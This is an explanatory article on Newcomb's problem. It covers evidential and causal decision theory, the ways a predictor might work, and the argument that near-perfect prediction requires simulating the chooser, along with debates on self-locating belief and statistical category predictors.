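# Whether predicting an agent requires simulating it, and how imperfect simulation affects rational choice

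## Newcomb's problem and the ways a choice can be predicted

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when you are unsure what will happen. In the puzzle, how much money you can win depends partly on what someone else predicted you would do. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about the answer.

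Part of the disagreement concerns the predictor. Most versions of the problem specify its accuracy but not its method. Some writers hold that a very accurate predictor would have to simulate you, meaning that it would run through your own steps of reasoning and read off the result. In that case, you might have to ask whether you are the person or the simulation. Others think the predictor could use ordinary statistics, a good theory of psychology or, if the chooser is a computer program, a proof of what the program will choose.

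### The boxes and the order of events

There are two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) sets out the order of events more carefully than most accounts of the problem do. You first spend a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may measure you and look into your history. The predictor then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to take both. After that, nobody can change the contents. You then enter a deliberation room with pencil, paper and as much time as you want, and you can reconsider anything you thought earlier. Finally, you choose, and you keep what you take.

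| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Filling the box before you choose guarantees that your deliberation cannot affect what is in it. Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prediction could also be made at the same moment as the choice, or even afterwards, as long as the choice had no effect on it. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random, which removes the incentive to evade prediction by randomizing.

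People disagree about whether to take one box or both. In his 1974 *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the remaining 22 proposed some form of cheating or held that the conditions, or the predictor, could not exist.

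### Two ways of counting the money

Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice, and suppose for simplicity that R is the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected value given that you perform it. If you one-box, the box is full with probability R. If you two-box, it is full only when the predictor has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − R. So the two acts are worth:

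- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The two values are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, or R = 0.5005, and EDT recommends one-boxing for any R above that.

The threshold is low, since a predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. Lewis showed that the predictor's accuracy has to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the unweighted average of the two has to exceed this threshold. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.55. Nozick nevertheless thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. At that accuracy the EDT values are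 $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both, and Neal suspects that many people would take one. Both Nozick and Neal are guessing about how people would behave.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Let p be the probability you assign, as you deliberate, to the opaque box being full. Your choice cannot alter the contents, so CDT uses the same p for both acts:

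- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. R does not appear in the comparison, so the recommendation is the same whether R is 0.6 or 0.9999. The payoff table shows this without probabilities, since the bottom entry in each column is $1,000 more than the top one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. Nozick illustrated the point with a friend who sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the opaque one. Whatever the friend sees, they would advise you to take both boxes if the rules let them speak.

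Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between EDT and CDT in statistical notation. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the expected payoff among agents who do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the expected payoff if an intervention set the act to a. In Newcomb's problem these expectations differ because agents who one-box mostly find a full box, but making someone one-box after the predictor has finished would not fill an empty one.

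Two-boxers accept that they will probably leave with $1,000, but they argue that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls such an act auspicious without being efficacious. In Gardner's column, Nozick illustrates the point with a man who may have inherited a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player. If he picks baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene, he gives up the career he prefers without improving his health prospects. Nozick thought everyone would find such reasoning "perfectly wild", and he asked one-boxers to explain how their own differs. He also conceded that a clear case cannot settle a hard one merely by resembling it, because whatever makes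 the hard case hard may be a reason to decide it differently.

The usual argument for taking both boxes relies on dominance, but some two-boxers reject it. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells present counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and instead defend two-boxing with a principle about guidance and actual value.

You can also judge the choice from before the problem begins, by asking which policy you would then have wanted to commit to, counting the effect of that commitment on the prediction. The best such policy is the ex ante optimal policy, and here it is to one-box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates expected payoffs of $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing when the predictor is right 75% of the time. These are the EDT figures at R = 0.75, because the paper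 uses an evidential notion of what is best ex ante.

They add a caveat about the causal version. If the predictor works from your DNA at birth, a follower of CDT who plans ahead at any later time will still plan to two-box, because no resolution can change the DNA the predictor used. If the predictor had instead interviewed you this morning, a resolution formed last night could have affected your answers, and CDT could recommend forming one. So even here the method of prediction matters, because it determines when the predictor gathers its evidence.

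### Why a high success rate is not enough

A predictor could be right 90% of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everybody, if 90% of people took both boxes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first saw no puzzle in the predictor's accuracy because he wrongly assumed that almost everyone takes both. A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is wrong about every one-boxer, so anyone who one-boxes gets nothing, and EDT agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes. The definition of R therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

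A subtler gap remains between how the predictor does with people in general and how you should expect it to do with you. Neal closes it with what he labels condition (k): nothing you know while deliberating should change your probability that the prediction is correct, given either choice. In symbols, with B standing for everything you know,

Pr(correct | you one-box, and B) = Pr(correct | you two-box, and B) = R.

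B includes the rules, the value of R, and whatever you have learned about the predictor's method. It also includes facts about you, such as that you live in Paris, hated your decision theory course, have a headache, and were first inclined to take one box.

A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal dissects, shows how easily the condition fails. An oracle named Cassandra predicts contestants' choices with 99% accuracy. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Her classmates in the audience have just scoffed at a woman who took one box. The student takes both, finds the opaque box empty and goes home with $1,000. Viger, Hefer and Viger seem to be laughing at her. But she could work out that the box was empty before she chose, because she knew what Cassandra had asked and what philosophy students tend to do. That knowledge made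 the 99% accuracy across contestants in general irrelevant to her. One-boxing would have been no evidence of a full box, so EDT would also have recommended taking both.

More generally, suppose you know which group the predictor has placed you in and that it forecasts one-boxing for members of that group with probability q. Then your probability that it is right is q if you one-box and 1 − q if you two-box. Both can equal R only if q and R are one half, and there is no puzzle at that accuracy.

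You can also doubt that the accuracy figure applies to you because you think you are unusual. If the philosophy student had spent years as a military intelligence officer, she might have reasoned that Cassandra could maintain her record with philosophy students while having no idea what to expect from one with her background. If a predictor is 90% accurate, it is not far-fetched to think you are among the 10% it gets wrong. At 99.99%, thinking you are an exception would be somewhat vain, and Neal grants that very high accuracy makes condition (k) easier to believe.

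So the predictor's method matters for EDT too, even though R is the only feature of the predictor in EDT's formula. You can use the advertised R in that formula only if condition (k) holds, which depends on how the predictor works and how much you know about how it works.

### How a predictor might work

The simplest way to predict someone's choice is from their past choices. Neal describes a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky that used this idea. Forty participants made several dozen other choices, then read that a program developed at MIT had analysed the pattern of their preferences and had already predicted their answer to a Newcomb problem played for points. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took one box.

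A category predictor instead places you in a group and bases its prediction on what other people in that group have chosen, as Cassandra did with philosophy students. The line between the two methods is not sharp, and Neal counts the MIT program as a category predictor in which each pattern of earlier answers is a category.

Nozick's predictor relies on psychological theory. In Gardner's column, Nozick suggests imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of terrestrial psychology and measures the state of your brain before predicting your choice. With a good enough theory, the student might predict the choice of someone quite unlike anyone they had met before. It is harder to say whether applying such a theory to a particular brain would differ from simulating that brain.

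If the chooser is a computer program and the predictor can read its code, the predictor may be able to prove what the program will choose. For example, a program might test whether an enormous number is prime and then return "one box" whatever the result. A predictor who knows that the test must eventually finish can prove that the program will return "one box" without knowing the result or running the test, which is nearly all of the program's work.

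A predictor can also simulate the agent's deliberation. In Neal's version, the predictor measures your brain and body in great detail while you are in the examination room, then runs your coming deliberation on a computer, faster than real time, and decides whether to fill the box based on what the simulated you chooses. Neal regards this as far beyond present technology. A physical duplicate would serve the same purpose. The predictor would copy you atom for atom, put the copy in a copy of the room, and watch what it takes.

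Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence", but he used the word broadly. A scale model of you would count as a replica, and so would beads on an abacus or marks on paper, if they matched your reasoning closely enough. He thought the most readily available replica is another person facing the same decision. Such a replica may be very poor and still exceed the 0.5005 accuracy threshold. So knowing that a predictor simulates you does not tell you how accurate it is, because a crude replica could be less accurate than a well-informed guess based on your age and education.

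### Three questions about the predictor

Whether accurate prediction needs simulation is a question about computation and about brains. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that it does, because anyone who could reliably predict your choice of boxes could also predict everything else about you. The first commenter doubted this. Neal agrees with Aaronson only about near-perfect predictors, with an accuracy of around 0.9999, and thinks that a predictor could use categories to reach an accuracy well above 0.5005.

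Whether you might be a simulation is a separate question, which depends on the philosophy of mind and on self-locating belief, your belief about which of several indistinguishable individuals you are. Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, and concludes that you could not tell whether you were the simulation. Someone who thinks the simulation would have no experiences can agree that the predictor runs one and still be quite sure they are not it. Cooper and colleagues raise the reverse possibility, that the predictor simulates nobody but you should perhaps still treat its prediction as a copy of yourself, because the prediction is bound to match what you do.

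Neither answer settles what to choose. The prediction method matters to a follower of EDT only insofar as it bears on condition (k). A follower of functional decision theory chooses as if setting the output of their decision function everywhere it is computed, so they can take one box without supposing that they might be the simulation. Lewis used simulation as his model of prediction and still held that it is rational to take the thousand, however reliable the process. Neal also reasons causally, but he takes both boxes from a category predictor and one box from a predictor that simulates him. If he might be the simulation, his choice might cause the predictor to put the $1,000,000 in the box.

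## The case that near-perfect prediction requires simulation

Neal and Aaronson independently made the same argument for taking one box. A predictor that is almost never wrong about you must be simulating you. You cannot tell whether you are that simulation, and if you are, your choice decides whether the predictor fills the opaque box. Neal first wrote this up in the 1980s, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected, and *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) contains a short version. Aaronson thought of it around 2002, posted it on his blog in 2005 and returned to it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he calls himself a one-boxer and writes that no other justification for one-boxing makes sense to him.

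### Why a reliable predictor would need a copy of you

In a blog post, Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor of your choice of boxes could predict everything else about you, because you could base that choice on any memory or feeling. He imagines someone standing in front of the boxes who finds the predictor arrogant and is reminded of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told them off for hiding candy bars under the bed. They count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. To forecast that choice reliably, a predictor would have to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy bars, and that the memory would come up just then.

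He calls the problem of predicting your choice "you-complete", a term modeled on one from complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are. In that field, a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a method of solving it would let you solve all the others in the class.

Neal reaches the same conclusion without the analogy. Your choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces while you deliberate, or on whether your pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as your thoughts. A purely statistical predictor could try to predict such choices by using more detail about you, down to the strengths of individual synapses. But the more detail it used, the less you would resemble anyone in its data, and it could use the detail only if it knew how brains work. In 2006 Neal argued that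 anyone who wants us to take the paradox seriously should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without an accurate simulation or backward causation.

In the comments on Aaronson's post, one reader objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes you take, which might involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could make the choice depend on any part you liked. Another reader doubted that people can base a decision on just anything, because their computing power is limited, and added that a predictor powerful enough to simulate you might be sufficient but not necessary for near-perfect prediction. Aaronson then narrowed his claim to say that the predictor must capture whatever your choice might be sensitive to, and must create another instance of you at least for the moment when you choose.

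The first commenter later joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you had heard of it and accepted it. The joke points to a gap in the argument, which infers what the predictor must know from what your choice could depend on. A predictor's accuracy depends on what people's choices actually depend on. If most people choose for one of a few familiar reasons, a predictor can be right about most of them without knowing details like where they went to summer camp.

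The gap narrows as the required accuracy rises. Suppose some people choose on a whim, so the predictor can only guess their choices and is wrong about half of them. Such people could make up at most one in five of the population if the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, and at most 2 in 10,000 if it is 0.9999. This is why Neal limits the claim to near-perfect predictors, and the limited claim is better than Aaronson's original one.

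Even a predictor that knows everything that might sway you is not obviously a copy of you. In the blog post, Aaronson closes this gap by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He says a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. The 2013 essay's reason for this definition is that no test could tell a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. If both respond to every situation exactly as you would, it is hard to justify calling one real and the other a model. Someone who thinks there is more to being you than how you respond will not accept this.

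### How your choice could fill the box

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online forum post, describes a sequence of events in which every cause comes before its effect. First, a simulated person sees two simulated boxes, hears that the predictor has already made its prediction, and chooses. The predictor then fills the real opaque box or leaves it empty according to that choice. The real person walks up to the real boxes only after this.

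While you deliberate, you do not know whether you are the real person or the simulated one. Aaronson notes that pinching yourself will not settle it, because the simulated you would feel the same pinch. If you are the real person, the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulated person, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box.

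Neal thinks this also answers Nozick's point about the friend who can see into the opaque box and would advise you to take both boxes. Your friend may not be there, since the predictor might be simulating you without simulating them. Neal says that if they are there and understand the set-up, they will advise you to take one box, presumably because they can't rule out being part of the simulation.

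In the simulation argument, you influence either the prediction or the real act, depending on whether you are the simulation or the real agent, and you do not know which you are. On another view, your choice settles an abstract fact about what your reasoning recommends. Cooper and colleagues point out that on this view you influence both the prediction and your act, since both reflect that fact.

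### What one-boxing is worth

Neal's 2026 paper calculates the payoffs assuming that you want the real person to get as much money as possible, whether you are that person or a simulation. The amounts below are what the real person receives.

| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real person takes one box | You are simulated, and the real person takes both |
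|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing dominates if you are real and one-boxing dominates if you are simulated, so neither dominates overall, and CDT has to weigh the possibilities. Neal assumes that nothing you know bears on which of the two you are, and gives each a probability of one half. The expected gain from one-boxing is then

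0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

R does not appear in this calculation. In Neal's model, R is the probability that the real and simulated versions of you choose alike, so changing it changes only how likely the other version is to take one box or both. The bottom row of the table shows that the other version's choice does not affect the gain from one-boxing. If you are real, one-boxing costs $1,000 whatever the simulation did, and if you are simulated, it is worth $1,000,000 whatever the real person does. This result depends on where the errors come from. If the simulation were perfect but a careless assistant sometimes filled the box wrongly, one-boxing in the simulation would no longer guarantee a full box, and the gain would depend on how often the assistant made mistakes.

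EDT also takes account of what your choice tells you about the other you. If you both take one box, the real person gets $1,000,000, and if you both take two, the real person gets $1,000. If you choose differently, the real person gets either $1,001,000 or nothing, depending on which of you is real. That averages $500,500 whichever option you picked. So the two acts are worth:

- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500
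- two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

The second terms cancel, and the gain from one-boxing is R × $999,000. That is $998,900 at R = 0.9999, $899,100 at R = 0.9 and $499,500 at R = 0.5. The last figure equals the CDT gain because at R = 0.5 your choice is no evidence of what the other you chooses, so EDT counts only its causal effect. When R is close to 1, the EDT gain is about twice the CDT gain. Neal explains that CDT counts the effect of one person's choice when two people face it. If both take one box, the real person is $999,000 (2 × $499,500) better off than if both take two.

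The conclusion holds even if the probabilities are unequal. If s is your probability of being the simulation, CDT favours one-boxing whenever s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, that is, when s is above 1 in 1,001. The argument can therefore affect what you should do even if you are not confident of any of its premises. The threshold is this low because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, s would have to be above 1 in 11.

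### Whether the simulation would be conscious

You can be unsure whether you are the simulation only if the simulation has experiences. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in producing other mental states and behaviour, whatever it is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation of your thinking has thoughts and feelings as you do.

If functionalism is false, the simulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. In that case, you would know that you were not the simulation, because you have experiences. Neal accepts that this would defeat the argument. He thinks you should then treat the predictor like one that uses statistics about people like you, and take both boxes, but he does not argue for this.

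So Neal's advice to take one box rests on a disputed theory of consciousness. But the threshold is so low that the zombie reply works only for someone who is very sure of it. If you think there is a 1% chance that functionalism is true, and that you are as likely to be the simulation as the real person if it is, your probability of being the simulation is about 0.5%. That is roughly five times what CDT needs to recommend taking one box. Neal assumes you know that the predictor uses simulation, but the result is the same if you are certain of functionalism and think there is only a 1% chance that the predictor uses simulation. If the opaque box held only $10,000, 0.5% would be far too low. Some people will also be reluctant to give up $1,000 because of a small chance that a theory of mind is true.

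### How sure you can be that you are the original

The philosopher Elga supports Neal's even split in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. Elga argues that he should now consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate.

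Dr. Evil cannot tell from his memories of growing up as an evil mastermind whether he is the original or the duplicate, because the duplicate has the same memories. Elga compares him to a man locked in the trunk of his car who knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When the man wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he should not be sure that it is 1:00.

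Elga's principle is that you should give equal credence to situations you cannot tell apart if they belong to the same possible world. It applies when you know that your world contains a duplicate of you, or that a predictor has simulated you. It does not imply that you are as likely as not to be a brain in a vat, because if your world contains no such brains, your situation and a brain's belong to different possible worlds.

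To argue for equal credence, Elga imagines researchers who duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss makes no difference to the duplication. When Al wakes, he could be in any of four situations: Al after heads, Al after tails, the duplicate after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga makes three claims about how confident he should be of heads:

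1. He should be 10% confident when he wakes.
2. He should still be 10% confident if he learns that he is Al.
3. He should still be 10% confident if he learns that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails.

Claim 2 means that "Al after heads" has a tenth of the combined probability of "Al after heads" and "Al after tails". Claim 3 means that it also has a tenth of the combined probability of "Al after heads" and "the duplicate after tails". So "Al after tails" and "the duplicate after tails" must be equally likely. Together with claim 1, this implies that the two situations after heads are also equally likely.

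The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a version in which the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes, knowing he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, has learned nothing about the coin and should still be 10% confident of heads. But someone who thinks that having Al's memories makes the person who wakes more likely to be Al will say that waking up is evidence for heads. Such an objector seems to have no reason to accept the third claim unless they already accept that Al and the duplicate are equally likely.

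Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to Elga's principle itself. He argues that such principles usually confuse risk, where you know the odds, with uncertainty, where you do not, and tend to produce incoherent views in certain paradoxical cases. He thinks Elga's principle has both faults. The first objection suggests that Dr. Evil may have no definite probability of being the duplicate.

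The objections weaken Elga's principle more than they weaken the case for one-boxing. A two-boxer who wants the real person to have the money has to be more than 99.9% sure of being the real person, and denying that the odds are even does not by itself justify that much confidence. If the agent has no definite probability of being the real person, CDT as usually stated does not determine a choice, so it does not support two-boxing either.

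Elga's principle also doesn't fit Neal's case perfectly. Elga's duplicates are in states that feel exactly the same, whereas a simulation that is sometimes wrong must at some point think or feel something different from the real person. This difference helps you only if you can tell which version of the thought belongs to the real person, and Neal assumes you can't.

### Whether the simulation would care about the real person

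Dr. Evil has a selfish reason to surrender, because the Force will torture him if he is the duplicate and refuses. The simulated participant in Newcomb's problem has no selfish reason to one-box, because the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the choice, and the real participant gets all the money. So the argument for one-boxing also assumes that the simulated participant wants the real one to be rich.

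Neal says that if you wouldn't care, as a simulation, what the real person receives, you should decide as if you were the real person, because a simulation's choice would make no difference to you. EDT then recommends one box and CDT recommends both, for the usual reasons. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that the simulation would act for its real counterpart and admits that the theory may fail on this point. Aaronson makes the same assumption. When a commenter worried about what boxes in a simulated world would contain, Aaronson replied that your goal "by assumption" is to maximise the earnings of your real-world self.

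Neal argues that indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it is never sure that it isn't the real person. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. He says that who you are changes from minute to minute, so if you cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble you, you would have no reason to care about your future self. This argument is weaker than the first. Most people think they have a special connection to their future selves, who will usually remember what they are doing now and live with the results. But the real participant will remember nothing from the simulation.

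Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, takes selfishness of this kind more seriously. Under that theory, a relative of FDT, you choose the policy with the highest expected value as judged before you observe anything. Dai was commenting on Bomb, a problem the philosopher William MacAskill had used to criticise FDT. You must take the left or the right box. The right one costs $100 and the left one is free, but the predictor has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted you would take the right one. It errs only once in a trillion trillion times. You look and see a bomb in the left box. Under FDT, you should take the left box anyway, because people who would do that almost never find a bomb there.

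Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb, and you do not know whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are selfish, you may conclude that you should take the right box, because the left box will kill you if you are real, and if you are the simulation, you will cease to exist as soon as you choose, whichever box you take. Wei Dai calls such values indexically selfish, because they concern whoever "I" turns out to refer to. Updateless decision theory cannot represent them, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. Following it therefore means being altruistic towards your copies. Wei Dai sees this as a possible problem for a theory of how humans should decide, because humans plausibly have such values, but not for a theory of how to build an AI, since there seems to be no reason to give an AI these values.

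Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would prefer, before looking, to commit to taking the left box. Wei Dai agreed, but pointed out that this person had not done so and could still say that the right box was now the rational choice. Wei Dai did not know how to answer that without showing that something is wrong with the person's values.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If you are indexically selfish, you can accept an even chance of being the simulation and still take both boxes, but only if you care almost nothing about the real person's winnings. At those odds, CDT still favours taking one box if, as the simulation, you would value a dollar for the real person at more than a thousandth of what it would be worth to you if you were real. Neal's 2006 paper also mentions a case in which selfishness does not matter, because you had always meant to give the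 money to a worthy charity. The charity benefits by the same amount whether you are the simulation or the real person.

### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

One of Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem is that participants believe they know everything about the set-up except the prediction, including that the predictor filled the boxes before they began to deliberate. Someone who might be the simulation does not know this. You could therefore say that prediction by simulation falls outside the problem, and Neal is willing to accept that.

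Neal's condition that participants have no interest in what any other participant receives is also a problem for the argument. If the simulation and the real person count as two participants, the condition rules out the concern for the real person that the argument needs. If they count as one, that concern is ordinary self-interest, but it is less clear what you are unsure of when you wonder which of them you are. Aaronson's blog post compares the two to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, who were the same man. By 2013 he was describing them as two entities "tethered together" with common interests, which fits Neal's calculation better.

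A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory that lets your choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The reply was that the simulated person and the real person make separate decisions, and only the simulated person's decision, which comes first, affects the prediction. Not knowing which of them you are is strange, but CDT can handle milder ignorance of the same sort, such as knowing that you are descended from someone famous but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild.

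Neal thinks it matters little whether the case counts as Newcomb's problem. If it does not, and near-perfect prediction is possible only by simulation, there are no Newcomb problems with a near-perfect predictor. If it does, CDT recommends taking one box in such problems, as EDT does. Either way, the strong intuition that you should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong is no reason to prefer EDT to CDT. This conclusion depends on simulation being the only way to predict so accurately. If a predictor could be that accurate without creating anyone who might be you, the intuition would count against CDT.

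### What Lewis overlooked

Lewis favored taking both boxes even though he modeled prediction as simulation. Neal finds it strange that the idea of a predictor simulating you has appeared several times in the literature, including in Lewis's work, without anyone noticing that you might be the simulation.

Lewis counted an atom-for-atom duplicate as a good sort of replica. Like Dr. Evil's duplicate, it would be in your position, with your memories and the same two boxes in front of it, and its choice would decide whether you got the million. The zombie reply is much less plausible for such a duplicate than for a computer simulation, because it would mean that an exact physical copy of a conscious person had no experiences. Lewis defended CDT, but if Neal's calculation is right, and Lewis would have cared about the original had he been the replica, CDT would have told him to leave the thousand.

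The oversight does no harm for most of the replicas Lewis had in mind. He was trying to show that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which each prisoner is a rough replica of the other, and prisoners know which of the two they are. People also don't normally wonder whether they are scale models or beads on an abacus. However, one contributor to the discussion of Bomb suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious, even if it isn't an explicit simulation. If that is true, a sufficiently elaborate arrangement of beads could be conscious.

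Leslie (1991) also thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points, but for a different reason. He imagines a universe in two halves, with an exact double of you in the other half. If you want a bird killed there, you need only throw a stone at one here, because your double is bound to do the same. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the other bird's death. You do not need to wonder which half you are in, so the argument avoids the questions about consciousness and self-locating belief that Neal's raises. But Leslie concedes that quasi-causing is not true causation, and a follower of CDT can still take both boxes while agreeing that the double will throw the stone.

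## The case that statistical prediction is enough

The argument from simulation applies only to predictors that are almost never wrong. A predictor that relied on statistics about groups of people would be less accurate and would not create a copy of you, but its accuracy could still exceed the 0.5005 needed for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. Neal argues that such a predictor is feasible with present-day technology and that you should take both boxes when facing it. Evidential decision theorists answer that the predictor's method makes no difference as long as your choice is still good evidence of the prediction.

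### How a category predictor works

A category predictor needs to know each group's share of the population and the fraction of its members who one-box. It can define groups by combining attributes. One of Neal's examples is people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. An attribute can help even if it has no effect on the choice. Height probably doesn't change how anyone reasons about boxes, but it is correlated with sex, which might.

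Suppose there are two groups. Group 1 makes up 80% of the population, and 5% of its members one-box. Group 2 makes up the other 20%, and 55% of its members one-box. An average 100 people then divide like this:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 76 |
| Group 2 | 11 | 9 |

The obvious rule is to predict that people will do what most of their group does. That rule is right about 11 of the 15 one-boxers (0.733) and 76 of the 85 two-boxers (0.894). But the standard problem requires the predictor to be equally accurate for both, and to achieve this it has to randomise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which it predicts one-boxing for members of groups 1 and 2. Its accuracy is then:

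- for one-boxers: (4p₁ + 11p₂) / 15
- for two-boxers: (76(1 − p₁) + 9(1 − p₂)) / 85

The highest accuracy the predictor can have on both one-boxers and two-boxers equally is 0.770, with p₂ = 1 and p₁ = 0.139. It still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group 2, but it also does so for a randomly chosen 13.9% of group 1. This raises its accuracy on one-boxers and lowers its accuracy on two-boxers.

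The equal-accuracy requirement can make the predictor forecast the minority choice for most of a group. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40% one-box, and nobody else one-boxes. The predictor does best by forecasting one-boxing for 94% of that group, although most of its members two-box. It then correctly predicts 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers.

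To collect the data, the predictor would have to deceive people, because their answers to a hypothetical question often differ from what they would do with real money. It would convince a sample of people that they faced a real predictor of accuracy R, perhaps by bribing others to vouch for it, and then check whether their choices allowed it to reach that accuracy. If not, it would try a lower R on new people. Neal admits that this search might never find a suitable R above 0.5005, but he thinks it very likely would.

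He has good reason to think so, because the groups need to differ only slightly. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups, and 51% of the first and 49% of the second take one box. Predicting one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second would be right for 51% of one-boxers and 51% of two-boxers. Surveys suggest much bigger differences. According to a forum post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, philosophers and atheists lean towards two boxes, while theists and users of the rationality forum LessWrong lean towards one. These are answers to a hypothetical question, but it would be surprising if the differences vanished entirely when the money was real.

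### What you may know about your group

Like Cassandra's philosophy student, you can ignore the predictor's overall accuracy if you know both your group and the predictor's rule. The opaque box is certainly full if you are in group 2, and full with probability 0.139 if you are in group 1, whatever you choose. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

If you know the rule but not your group, your choice is evidence about which group you are in. Of the 15 one-boxers in the table, 11 are in group 2, so if you one-box you have a 73% chance of being in that group. If you two-box, your chance is 9 in 85, or 11%. Everyone in group 2 gets a full box, as does 13.9% of group 1, so the probability that your box is full is

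- if you one-box: 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770
- if you two-box: 0.106 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230.

These are the probabilities the standard problem requires. People could easily not know their group if the predictor sorts them by brain volume or gene variants, but they would probably know it if the predictor sorts them by age.

You might also know your group but know nothing about how its members choose. Neal calculates what you should then expect from a predictor with an overall accuracy of 0.7. If there are two groups of equal size, you should expect it to be right about you with probability 0.7. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the probability is 0.717 for someone in the larger group and 0.631 for someone in the smaller. Facts that only you know can also change this probability. In an example with equal groups, someone who knows they have a trait that only 20% of people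 share, such as having developed a headache while deliberating, should expect an accuracy of about 0.56.

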